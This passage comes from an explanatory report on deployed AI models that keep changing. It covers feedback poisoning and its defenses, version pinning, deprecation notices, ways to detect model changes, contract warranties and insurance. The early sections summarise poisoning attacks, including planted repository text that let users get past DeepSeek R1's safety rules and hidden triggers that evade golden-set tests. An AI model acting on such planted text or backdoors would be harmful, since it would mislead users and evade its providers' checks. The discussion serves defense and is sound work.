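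Some other offensive replies were not direct repetitions. A later account in the AI Incident Database says the repeating function was built in, but that Tay also absorbed language from its attackers and used it unprompted. According to PCWorld, many people believed that Tay learned phrases by repeating them, but Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked. Even if Tay did reuse what people had told it, it may have stored their words outside its weights. The case is therefore poor evidence about poisoning a model through training, though it does show how quickly users will organize to misuse a public bot.

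Banerjee and Aarne describe a more recent attack on a language model's training data. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, which DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safety rules. It reached the model through data DeepSeek collected from the web, not through customers' ratings.

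Neither Banerjee and Aarne nor Hillel and colleagues cite a confirmed attack on the feedback loop of a production language model. Banerjee and Aarne discuss gaming thumbs-up ratings only as something an attacker could do. The absence of a cited case is weak reassurance, because a provider might choose not to announce a successful attack, or might not notice it, since a slightly worse answer about one company would look like an ordinary mistake.

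### What defenses catch and what they miss

A provider can start by limiting how many ratings it uses from each account. Bursztein recommends either such a cap or giving less weight to each additional report from the same person. With a cap of five ratings per account, the 100 poisoned examples in the false-news test would require 20 accounts. That would stop a lone customer with a grudge, but not someone willing to buy accounts. Bursztein says such limits have helped create a black market in fake accounts and internet addresses. Requiring a paid subscription or a verified identity would make an attack more expensive.

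Removing duplicates would catch an attacker who submits the same conversation repeatedly, but it is less useful against one who rewords it. When Hillel and colleagues varied the wording of their attack, it worked at least as well as it did with a single version. A provider could instead group conversations by meaning and limit each group's influence, but this could also limit the influence of honest users, many of whom ask similar questions or report the same fault after a product launch.

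Filters that look for suspicious content have a mixed record. Baumgärtner and colleagues found detection ineffective because their poisoned answers closely resembled the clean ones. According to Banerjee and Aarne's summary of *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a language model used as a filter missed the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. But in both studies the attacker controlled the text of the training examples. An ordinary user has to get the model to produce the wanted answer, which can leave an odd prompt in the record. A provider could exclude ratings for any answer that mostly repeats what the user supplied. That might stop the contrived conversations in *LLM Hypnosis*, but it would miss a programmer who accepts insecure suggestions during normal work.

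Delaying training gives investigators time to spot a group of accounts acting together and remove their ratings. It also slows an attacker's experiments. If a provider releases a new checkpoint every five hours, the attacker can query it that same day to see whether the poisoned ratings worked, then adjust. With monthly updates, each experiment takes a month. But delay would make training like Cursor's less effective, and investigators may still find little evidence of a patient attacker who uses each account sparingly.

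Other defenses examine the model after training. Bursztein advises comparing each new version with the previous one on the same traffic, and requiring it to pass a fixed "golden" set of examples before launch. Providers should keep those examples out of the feedback data so that attackers can't influence them. Such a test could catch a general rise in insecure code if it included examples that check code security. It would almost certainly miss a false statement about one regional bank, and would miss a trigger that only the attacker knew. The general-knowledge test in *LLM Hypnosis* likewise missed the poisoning because its questions covered other topics.

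Providers can also reduce the influence of ratings. Baumgärtner and colleagues weakened their attack by training the reward model and the language model on separate data. For some tasks, a provider can replace ratings with automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests, which leaves no ratings to poison. But code can pass every functional test and still use insecure connections, so the checks need to cover security too. If a provider kept records of which accounts' ratings went into each checkpoint, it could recover from an attack by retraining from an earlier checkpoint without the hostile data.

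None of these measures gives a customer a limit on how much an attacker could change. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, have calculated such limits for much simpler systems, against an attacker who watches every update and adapts. One of their examples is a program that estimates an average by moving a little towards each new data point:

θ_new = (1 − η)θ + ηz

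Here θ is the current estimate, z is the new data point and η is a small step size. Suppose each data point has a probability ε of coming from the attacker. If the true average is μ and the attacker's points average a, then in the long run the estimate settles around

(1 − ε)μ + εa

so the attack shifts it by ε(a − μ). An attacker who supplies 1% of the data, and whose values can't average more than 10 units from the truth, can shift the long-run average by at most 0.1 units, however long the attack lasts. Adding noise or pulling the estimate towards a fixed value can limit other kinds of damage, at some cost in accuracy.

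Bose and colleagues also worked out limits for simple classifiers that sort data into two groups, but they left other learning methods to future work. Their calculation requires knowing how far one data point can move the estimate and what harm that does. In a language model, one rating can adjust billions of weights, and the harm depends on which question a customer asks next.

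## What does pinning a model version guarantee, and for how long?

A customer worried about hostile ratings or careless updates can pin a model version, which means calling a named snapshot whose weights stay the same until the provider retires it. Ratings submitted later can't affect the snapshot, but any poisoning already in it will remain. The guarantee covers only the weights and usually lasts about a year, though in two recent cases at Google it lasted about two months.

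### Which names stay fixed

Customers can easily pin a model by accident, or think they have pinned one when they haven't. Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model IDs with the Claude 4.6 generation, so `claude-opus-4-6` looks like an alias but refers to one fixed snapshot. The similar name `claude-opus-4-5` is an alias, and customers who want to pin that model have to add the date.

OpenAI offers dated snapshots such as `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13`, along with shorter names that it can redirect from one snapshot to another. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI moved `gpt-realtime-mini`, a voice model, from the October 2025 snapshot to the December one on January 13, 2026. Customers could still call the old version by its dated name until July 23. The changelog lists the GPT-6 models under undated names such as `gpt-6-astra`, so a customer has to check elsewhere whether a dated version exists.

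The alias `chat-latest` changes most often. OpenAI released it on May 5, 2026 and had updated it five times by November 24, at intervals of about three to nine weeks. OpenAI also changed its definition from the Instant model in ChatGPT in May to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers by August. OpenAI recommends other models for production and suggests using `chat-latest` to try out improvements.

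Google classifies its Gemini model names as stable, preview, latest or experimental. It recommends a stable model for most production software but says only that stable models "usually don't change". Google switches a "latest" name to a new model at every release, with two weeks' notice by email, and the new model can be a preview or experimental one.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and lets customers choose an upgrade policy for each deployment. Azure can upgrade the deployment when Microsoft names a new default version, upgrade it only when Microsoft retires the current version, or never upgrade it automatically. With the last option, the customer's software stops working when Microsoft retires the version.

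### How behavior changes when the weights don't

The serving faults of August and September 2025 show how unevenly a problem can affect customers who call the same snapshot. Starting on August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for longer inputs. A change to Anthropic's traffic balancing then raised the share to its peak of 16% on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, while on Amazon's Bedrock service the share of affected requests never exceeded 0.18%.

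A separate fault corrupted the output of some servers that used Google's TPU chips. InfoQ reports that it affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and each kind needs its own software, so a fault can affect only some customers.

Anthropic says in its postmortem, which Willison excerpts, that it never reduces a model's quality because of demand, time of day or server load. That is a useful promise about intentions, but it can't rule out bugs.

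Providers sometimes improve a model without changing its name. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. When it made a similar fix to GPT-5.4 in March, it told customers they didn't need to do anything. Neither changelog entry makes clear whether any weights changed. An insurer that had tested GPT-6 Sol on photographs of damaged cars the day before the September fix would probably want the fix, but it would have to repeat the test.

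OpenAI also made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster in February 2026 and confirmed that the weights were unchanged. With GPT-6 Astra, it added monitoring that can stop an agent's conversation for review, so a customer could see a task end early even though the model would have continued.

An application's settings can also change while its model stays pinned, as happened in Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic says users could have restored the higher reasoning level, but most kept the new, lower default. Customers who want stable behavior should therefore set the reasoning level explicitly, keep their own copy of the system prompt and control when they update the software that calls the model.

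### How a customer can check which model is answering

Providers usually return a model name with each answer, and the simplest check is to record it. This can show that an alias now points to a different model, but it relies on the provider's label and won't reveal a serving fault.

Customers can catch large changes by repeating a set of test prompts. If a model gets 90% of 200 questions right, the standard error of that score is about 2 percentage points, so a 1-point drop would be indistinguishable from chance variation. Intermittent faults are even harder to detect. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a customer sending 100 test prompts a day would have had fewer than one misrouted per day on average, rising to about 16 at the 16% peak.

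A customer can get more information from the same prompts by comparing the whole distribution of answers instead of a score. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from a commercial service with answers from a trusted copy of the same model. Their most effective tests used a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

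Here a and a′ are two answers from the service to the same prompt, b and b′ are two answers from the trusted copy, and k measures how similar two texts are. If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is zero apart from random variation. The test shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the result each time, which shows whether the original result is larger than chance would produce.

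In the simplest version, k is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, so the formula becomes the sum of the squared differences in probability. If the trusted copy answers "yes" 90% of the time and the service answers "yes" 70% of the time, the result is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

With about ten answers per prompt, a version of the test that compared strings of text had a median detection rate of 77% across several kinds of alteration, such as compressing the weights. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave a different distribution of answers from Meta's published weights. Those results are from 2024, but the method doesn't depend on the model's age.

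Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy to compare the service against, but they can save a large set of answers on the day they approve the model and use those as the reference. Testing later answers against them can show that something has changed since approval, but not that the service was working properly on that day.

Token probabilities make detection much cheaper, as Chauvin and colleagues showed with their hourly one-letter prompt. If the provider hides those probabilities, a customer can estimate them by asking the same short question many times. The most useful questions are ones on which the model is undecided. Let p be the probability of one of two possible answers, and let δ be a small shift in the model's underlying preference, on the same scale as s in the earlier rating example. The shift changes p by about p(1 − p)δ, while the standard error from n answers is √(p(1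 − p)/n). The size of the change relative to the noise is therefore

δ√(n · p(1 − p))

which is largest when p is 50%. Detecting the same shift when p is 1% takes about 25 times as many answers.

Newer models make both approaches harder. OpenAI does not return log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra or let customers change its temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. Customers also can't turn off its reasoning, so they may have to pay for reasoning even to get a one-word answer. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its October 2026 API version, and Google deprecated its own in July. The providers may have good reasons for these changes, but customers now have fewer cheap ways to check a model.

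None of these methods identifies the cause of a change, so a customer who reports a change should include saved prompts, answers and times. The provider can compare those with its own records of what it changed.

### How long a pinned version lasts

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model. For most current models, it also gives a tentative earliest retirement date, usually a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is November 9, 2027. Anthropic retires models mainly to free capacity for new ones. Requests to a retired model currently fail, but the company has committed to preserving the weights long-term and hopes to make past models available again.

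OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, such as those made for chat or coding. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons.

The table shows the notice that providers gave for several models in 2026.

| Model | Notice given | Access ends | Notice period | What happens next |
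|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30 | November 30 | 61 days | Requests fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23 | January 22, 2027 | 60 days | Requests fail |
| GPT-5 | June 11 | December 11 | 6 months | Requests fail |
| GPT-4o, two snapshots | October 14 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months | Requests fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2 | December 1 | 29 days | Requests go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
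| Gemini 4 Argon | December 1 | December 15 | 14 days | Requests go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

The same snapshot can have different retirement dates on different platforms. For the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, an answer on Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's help site, gives a retirement date of March 31, 2026 for Azure's Standard deployments and October 1, 2026 for several other deployment types. OpenAI will keep the snapshot in its own API until January 14, 2027. Microsoft also scheduled automatic upgrades of Standard deployments of an older GPT-4o snapshot to start on March 9, 2026, about three weeks before retirement. Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate.

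Chat users tend to get less warning than API customers. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, but it made no changes to the API at that time.

### Why did GPT-4o get only three months' notice?

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that this is half the notice OpenAI's policy promises for generally available models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* already contained the six-month promise in August. OpenAI has given no public reason for the shorter notice.

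The exception for specialized variants probably doesn't explain the short notice, because these were general-purpose models. OpenAI had also given six months' notice for an older GPT-4o snapshot and for GPT-4.1 nano. A safety or compliance concern is possible, but OpenAI did not cite one, and a problem with GPT-4o alone would not explain why GPT-4.1 is also on the list. On the public evidence, OpenAI gave less notice than it promised in its policy. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

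OpenAI has also changed the policy. The August version promised three months' notice for specialized variants and did not mention image models. The current version adds image generation models to the three-month group. On November 10, OpenAI gave three months' notice for its image model `gpt-image-2`, after giving about six for the previous generation. A customer who chose `gpt-image-2` over the summer could reasonably have expected the longer period.

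When a provider retires a base model, it also retires the models fine-tuned from it. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4o on its own claim letters, for example, will lose that version on January 14. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining fine-tuning customers on January 6. Digital Matters concludes that these customers have no OpenAI base model left to retrain. They will have to reproduce the behavior with prompts or train another company's model.

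### When a provider replaces a model instead of shutting it down

Google now often redirects requests for an old model to a newer one. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a generally available model on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, Google announced that it was automatically redirecting requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The release notes contain no earlier warning of the change, though Google may have emailed customers.

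A provider may replace a model within months of saying it is not deprecated. On September 18, Google wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google gave that notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on November 2 and began redirecting requests on December 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro customers now get a model from the cheaper Flash line, with different settings and stricter rules for calling tools.

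Redirecting requests from a retired model to another one suits a small website whose owner would rather have a slightly different chatbot than a broken one. It is a poor choice for a bank that has approved one version, because a model the bank hasn't tested starts answering customers under the approved name. A failed request is disruptive, but the bank will notice it. Google Cloud, Google's platform for businesses, typically returns an error when software calls a retired model, so the same company can offer both arrangements. If the response includes the model's name, the bank can program its software to reject answers from any version it hasn't approved.

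### Withdrawal without notice

A government can end access to a model faster than any retirement policy allows. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on July 1. The 60-day notice period gave customers no protection from the interruption.

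Anthropic's published deprecation history has no entry for the episode because the company did not formally retire the models, so a customer who judged reliability from that history would miss it. Pinning did not help either, since a version name is useful only while the provider is allowed to serve the model. The practical protection is to test a substitute in advance, preferably one from another provider.

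### When is pinning worth it?

Pinning makes the most sense when mistakes have serious consequences and testing is slow. It gives a customer time to look for negative flips, which are cases the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong, before switching. But a pinned model doesn't get later improvements to the weights, including better resistance to misuse, and it stays exposed to data drift.

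Pinning also tends to combine many small changes into one large one. Software pinned to the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will skip several generations when it moves to GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends. Luna costs less per token, but it reasons before answering by default. Digital Matters warns that this can raise total costs, slow responses and break tool calls in older software. A customer who upgraded every year would have handled these differences in stages.

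The notice period can also be too short for the customer's own procedures. If a bank needs ten weeks to approve a model, a 60-day notice runs out before the bank finishes. The bank should start testing a replacement when the provider releases one, before any retirement notice arrives. OpenAI recommends running representative requests on both models and comparing the answers, speed and cost. OpenAI has also scheduled its evaluation dashboard to close on November 30, 2026, so customers need somewhere else to keep those tests.

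A customer that needs the same weights for many years can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The customer then decides when to change both the weights and the serving software, but it has to find and fix serving faults itself and may have to accept a less capable model.

### Why a product updated every few hours is hard to pin

If a provider releases a checkpoint every R hours and supports each one for S hours, it has to keep about S/R versions available at once. With five-hour updates and Anthropic's 60-day notice period, that comes to

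(60 × 24) / 5 = 288 versions

Storing the copies is much cheaper than serving them. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, so 288 copies would fill 288 terabytes, which a large company can afford. Serving is expensive because a model has to be loaded onto chips before it can answer quickly, and those chips sit partly idle if only a few customers use that version.

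Pinning would also interfere with training like Cursor's, because customers who stayed on last month's checkpoint would supply only stale data.

Customers would also have trouble choosing which checkpoint to pin, because a checkpoint's faults may become apparent only after later ones have replaced it. A customer who had pinned Composer when it asked needless questions would have kept getting them after Cursor fixed the reward.

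A provider could instead release a less frequently updated version alongside the fast-changing one. If it chose one checkpoint each quarter, tested it thoroughly and supported it for six months, it would need to serve only two pinned versions at a time. Customers on the quarterly releases would wait up to three months for improvements that others received the same day.

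## What do contracts promise about a model's behavior?

Pinning can keep a model's weights the same, but a customer needs a contract to be compensated if an update breaks their software. Standard business terms promise very little about behavior. OpenAI and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, promise that their services will match the documentation. Anthropic's standard terms contain no promise about performance. None of these providers commits to a rate of correct answers, and a customer's main remedy for a bad update is to stop using the service.

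Six legal terms come up repeatedly in these documents:

- Express warranty: a promise about the product that the seller makes in the contract.
- Implied warranty: a promise that the law adds by itself, for example that a product is fit for ordinary use.
- Disclaimer: a clause in which the seller declines to give a warranty.
- Service-level agreement: a measured target, usually for availability, with a credit if the provider misses it.
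- Indemnity: a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider brings a certain kind of claim.
- Liability cap: the most that one side can owe the other.

### What the standard terms warrant

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* both make the customer responsible for checking outputs and cap liability at a year's fees. Anysphere has a *Master Services Agreement* for businesses and separate *Terms of Service* for users whose employer has no such agreement.

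| | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, business | Anysphere, business | Anysphere, other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | Matches the documentation "in all material respects" | None | Performs "substantially" as documented | None |
| Who must check outputs | Customer | Customer | Customer | User |
| Limit on changes | Notice if an update materially reduces functionality | None in the main terms | No change that would "materially limit or adversely affect" the service | None |
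| Way out after a bad update | Leave on 30 days' notice | Leave at any time | Leave if a breach lasts 30 days after notice, with a refund of unused prepaid fees | Stop using it |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |

Apart from the promises in the first row, all three companies provide their services "as is" and disclaim the implied warranties.

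The value of the documentation warranty depends on what counts as documentation. OpenAI defines it as the documentation it gives the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A customer might argue that this includes the deprecation policy, and that OpenAI therefore broke its warranty when it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o instead of six. OpenAI could reply that a retirement schedule does not describe how the service performs. A claim about the model's behavior would be weaker still, because documentation mostly explains which requests a model accepts and what its settings do, and rarely gives a figure that a bad answer could contradict. The provider also writes the documentation and can revise it along with the model.

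Anthropic's customers can't make even this argument. The company promises in its documentation not to change the weights behind a model ID, but its commercial terms contain no warranty that the service will match the documentation. Anthropic can also end the whole agreement on 30 days' notice, half the notice it promises before retiring a model.

Individual Cursor users have the weakest position. Anysphere can change or remove features they have paid for without telling them, and accepts no liability for doing so. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, found this clause in a version of Anysphere's terms dated September 3, 2026. These users' reactions are also the most likely to train Composer.

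According to ConductAtlas's summary of Google's cloud terms, Google disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows but must give 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service or an important function. That probably doesn't guarantee a year's notice for each model version. In a 2020 version of the terms, Google owed no such notice if it replaced the service with a "materially similar" one, and a newer Gemini model might well qualify.

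A service-level agreement wouldn't help much either. In an older copy of the cloud terms, Google gives credits for downtime, up to half of the month's bill for the affected service. Those credits wouldn't apply to a model that is available but gives wrong answers.

### The right to leave after a bad update

Of OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere, only OpenAI promises in its business terms to tell customers about an update that makes the service worse. If an update "materially reduces" the functionality of the service, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to terminate on 30 days' notice. This wording is in the May 2025 agreement and in OpenAI's version for US federal agencies, which the General Services Administration approved on April 30, 2026. ConductAtlas also recorded the five-day termination right in OpenAI's live terms in August 2026, and dates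 that agreement to January 1, 2026.

The clause works best when OpenAI deliberately removes a feature. It is much less useful for negative flips, which OpenAI may not know about. If the average score went up, OpenAI may believe the update improved the service. The five business days begin only if OpenAI sends a notice, and that is too little time for most customers to test whether the change affects them.

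Leaving can also be expensive. Under the May 2025 terms, fees are generally non-refundable, and if an agreement ends early, any unpaid minimum commitment is due immediately unless the customer terminated "for cause". The agreement does not define that phrase, which most naturally refers to a breach by OpenAI, and an update that OpenAI was entitled to make is not obviously a breach. A customer that had committed to spend $500,000 and had paid $200,000 could end up in a dispute over whether it owes the remaining $300,000. Customers considering a minimum commitment should ask OpenAI to clarify whether such an update counts as cause before they sign.

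Anysphere's promise to businesses is stronger because it limits the change itself and doesn't depend on a notice. But the wording is ambiguous. A change must not "materially limit or adversely affect" the service, and "materially" may apply only to "limit." In that case, any update that makes the service worse for a customer could be a breach, which would be surprisingly strict for a product whose weights have changed every few hours. Anysphere would presumably read "materially" as applying to both verbs.

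The remedy also fits poorly with rapid updates. The customer must give written notice and wait 30 days for Anysphere to fix the breach. At one every five hours, Anysphere could release 144 checkpoints in that time. The fault might disappear without a deliberate fix, then return in a later checkpoint after the customer has lost its right to terminate.

### What could an insurer recover?

Suppose an insurer's claims-handling assistant receives 20,000 valid requests a month and wrongly refuses 2% of them. An update raises that rate to 7%, so staff have to handle another 1,000 requests a month at $12 each. The insurer needs two months to trace the problem. It pays the model's provider $10,000 a month, which makes the liability cap $120,000.

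To recover anything, the insurer first has to identify a broken promise. Anthropic has made no promises about performance. OpenAI has promised that its service will match its documentation, which is unlikely to include a refusal rate for insurance claims. The insurer would have a better case if OpenAI had published a specific statement, such as that the update reduced unnecessary refusals, but the insurer would still have to show that the statement covered requests like its own.

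Anysphere's wording would give the insurer its best argument, because refusing 1,000 more valid requests a month plainly affects the service for the worse. This part of the example is hypothetical, because Anysphere bars customers from sending it data covered by certain US health and financial privacy laws. But another provider could use the same wording.

The insurer would then have to prove that the update caused the refusals before the kind of loss mattered. It would need saved requests and answers from before and after the update, and it would have to rule out changes in its own prompts or in the claims themselves.

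| Loss over two months | Amount | Could the insurer recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time on 2,000 extra refusals | $24,000 | Perhaps, if it proves a breach and the loss counts as direct |
| Profit from policyholders who leave | $40,000 | Normally no, under all three sets of terms |
| Extra cost of a replacement service | $15,000 | No from Anthropic; arguable under the others |
| A policyholder's lawsuit over a refused claim | $50,000 | The indemnities do not cover it |

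On these terms the insurer would most likely recover nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic. With Anysphere's wording it might recover the $24,000, plus any unused prepaid fees if it terminated the contract, but the legal costs could easily exceed that. The cap hardly matters here, because the missing warranty and the excluded types of loss rule out most of the claim, leaving less than the cap. It would matter if the assistant had wrongly approved, say, $2 million of fraudulent claims. Even if the insurer proved a breach and showed that the loss was direct, it could normally recover no more than $120,000.

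The lawsuit could even leave the insurer owing money to its provider. Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, customers must indemnify the company against third-party claims related to the applications they build. If the policyholder also sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the insurer to pay its costs. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which covers the customer's inputs and uses that break Anthropic's rules.

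### Exceptions to the limits

The providers do accept one kind of risk from outputs. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend its indemnity to claims that a business customer's use of an output infringes someone's intellectual property. The indemnity doesn't apply if, for example, the customer turned off a relevant safety feature or modified the output. Anthropic and Anysphere offer similar indemnities. Google covers claims about both its training data and the generated output. None of these indemnities would help a policyholder whose valid insurance claim the assistant refused.

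Serious misconduct can lift some of the limits. Under OpenAI's terms, gross negligence or willful misconduct removes both the cap and the bar on indirect losses. Under Anysphere's, it removes only the cap, so lost profits stay excluded. Anthropic's terms make an exception only for indemnities. All three companies apply their limits only as far as the law permits, and a court may refuse to enforce some of them. Failing to spot a five-point rise in refusals among one customer's requests would probably not count as gross negligence, but knowingly shipping a version that failed a safety test might.

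Customers get less contractual protection when they use test versions. OpenAI excludes anything it labels alpha, beta or preview from customers' right to terminate after a bad update, and accepts no liability for these versions. Google (2026) limited its additional AI indemnity for Gemini models to generally available versions in an April 2026 list that has since been replaced. A customer who moves from a stable model to a preview for better answers may therefore give up legal protection without noticing.

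Customers take on more responsibility when they use agents. OpenAI makes users of its agentic features responsible for supervising the agents and for what the agents do. If the insurer let such an agent pay claims without review, it would struggle to blame OpenAI for a mistaken payment.

### Who should bear the risk of an update?

Providers have good reasons not to warrant a model's behavior in general. The same model may be used to sort insurance claims and to write wedding speeches. The provider doesn't choose the customer's prompts and often can't know which answers are correct. If a claim may have been wrongly refused, for example, the insurer is far better placed than the provider to decide whether it was valid under the policy. A provider that earns $120,000 a year from a customer also can't sensibly take on several million dollars of risk from decisions it never sees.

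But customers have an equally good argument that they shouldn't bear all the risk of an update merely because they chose the original prompt. Only the provider knows what it changed and can delay the release or restore the old weights. An insurer can test its assistant for weeks and then receive a different model through the same alias.

I think these arguments are compatible because they concern different promises. A provider can't reasonably promise that its model will refuse no more than 2% of valid claims everywhere, but it can promise that a new version won't do much worse than the old one on a set of claims both sides agreed on beforehand. The customer identifies the valid claims, and the provider takes responsibility for changes to the model. The standard terms treat intellectual property similarly. Providers cover infringement, which depends partly on their choice of training data,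 but exclude problems the customer introduced.

This would still leave the insurer with the original 2% of errors, and with any errors on claims unlike those in the test.

### Can insurance fill the gap?

Some insurers will cover a model's performance if the parties can measure it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold such cover, called aiSure, since 2018. In its basic form, an AI company promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re covers the cost if the model falls short. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, but not every mistake. One example at the time was a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

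The choice of threshold determines how much such a policy is worth. Suppose the claims insurer buys cover that starts when wrongful refusals exceed 5%, and the policy pays $12 for each refusal above that level. After the update, 7% of 20,000 requests are wrongly refused, so the policy pays for the two points above the threshold:

(0.07 − 0.05) × 20,000 × $12 = $4,800 a month

The update added $12,000 a month in staff costs, and the policy would cover 40% of that. With a threshold of 3%, it would cover 80% but would presumably cost more. The parties also have to agree on who decides whether a refusal was wrong and how many requests to check. If the true rate of wrong refusals were 7%, a random sample of 1,000 valid requests would usually show a rate between about 5.4% and 8.6%, so even a real breach might be close enough to the threshold to dispute.

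Retraining makes this kind of cover harder to price, because an underwriter who tested one version has little evidence about the next. An insurer could limit cover to a named version, require a new assessment after each update, or monitor performance continuously and adjust the premium. Limiting cover to a named version suits a pinned model, but only continuous monitoring seems practical for a model that changes every few hours.

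A shared update can also cause many claims at once, a problem that fire insurers mostly avoid because fires usually damage one building at a time. A bad checkpoint can reach every customer on the same afternoon, so an insurer that covered 500 businesses using one model could face 500 claims. It would have good reason to limit its total exposure to each provider, or to exclude updates that it hadn't approved.

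The provider's terms may complicate the monitoring. Anysphere forbids a business customer from giving benchmark results to any third party unless it includes everything needed to replicate the test. A customer that shares a score with its insurer might therefore have to hand over its confidential test cases too.

### What government buyers have obtained

Governments can negotiate better terms than most companies. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22, which tells federal agencies buying AI to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. It also encourages contract terms that require notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components.

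OpenAI's federal agreement goes further by preventing any "material reduction" in the services from taking effect for the government until an authorized official agrees to it. OpenAI must refund unused fees if it discontinues a service the agency has paid for. The agreement also removes the customer's duty to indemnify OpenAI and requires both sides to sign any material change to the terms.

The consent clause is the strongest protection against updates in any of these contracts, though it leaves "material reduction" undefined. As under the ordinary terms, a dispute over a five-point rise in refusals would start with whether the rise was material. But OpenAI would need consent before making a material reduction, while an ordinary customer can only leave afterwards.

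OpenAI can also give this promise more easily to the government than to all its customers. Agencies can use a separate environment that meets federal security rules, where new features may arrive late or not at all. OpenAI could hold back an update there without delaying it for other customers. If thousands of companies each had a veto over changes to one shared model, the provider would have to keep many versions running or stop updating it.

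The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, revised in 2025, are a voluntary template for public bodies. They allow the supplier to use the buyer's data only to carry out the contract, unless the parties agree otherwise. This helps protect confidentiality, but it doesn't stop the supplier from using other customers' data to change the model.

A buyer should also check whether a ban on training covers users' reactions to the model's output as well as the content itself. Anysphere needs a business customer's agreement to train on the customer's code or on the suggestions the customer receives. But it may use "Usage Data", which includes data about how the customer interacts with the service, to improve the product. A record that a programmer rejected a suggestion might count as Usage Data even if the suggestion itself does not. OpenAI likewise reserves broad rights over "Feedback" about its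 services. A buyer that wants to keep its ratings, edits and acceptances out of training should name them in the contract.

### A clause that a learning provider could keep

The following draft is for the insurer's assistant. Its numbers are only examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt it.

1. Before the service starts, we will agree with you on a test of 2,000 valid requests. We will not use the test, or the model's answers to it, for training.
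2. We will run the test on the version you approve, and on each new version before it handles your requests.
3. If a new version wrongly refuses at least two percentage points more of the test requests than the approved version did, we will not use it for you without your written consent.
4. If we use such a version by mistake, we will restore one that passed within one business day of finding out. We will credit you 10% of that month's fee for each day you were affected, up to the full fee.
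5. We will tell you about each new version within two business days and give you its test result.
6. If we can no longer offer you a version that passes, you may leave without paying the rest of your commitment, and we will refund your unused prepaid fees.
7. We do not promise how the model will handle requests outside the test.

The provider can meet all of these duties because they concern its own testing, releases and payments. In the example, the third item would almost certainly have stopped the update, since refusals rose by five points. Comparing each version with the one the customer approved also prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed.

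The cost of testing depends on how often the model changes. If it were updated every five hours, the provider would run about 9,600 test requests a day for this one customer. That might be acceptable for short answers but expensive for an agent that works for an hour on each task. A provider could offer the clause only with a slower release schedule, and charge more for it.

The test will become outdated as the insurer's products and policyholders change, so the insurer and the provider should replace some of the requests every few months and rerun the approved version on the new set. The insurer should also keep a private set, because the provider might otherwise tune the model to the shared test.

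The clause needs to go in the order form. Under OpenAI's agreement, a signed order form takes priority over the standard terms, but terms in a customer's purchase order have no effect. Anysphere's order form also takes priority over its standard terms.

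## What does the law require of products that keep learning?

The draft clause for the insurer is a private agreement about which future changes are acceptable. For some products that could injure people, regulators likewise approve a range of changes before the manufacturer makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for AI in medical devices, and the EU's AI Act will allow something similar for high-risk systems from December 2027. Neither covers an ordinary chatbot or code editor. Users of those products depend on more general laws, which protect consumers and injured people much better than they protect businesses.

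### How the FDA approves changes in advance

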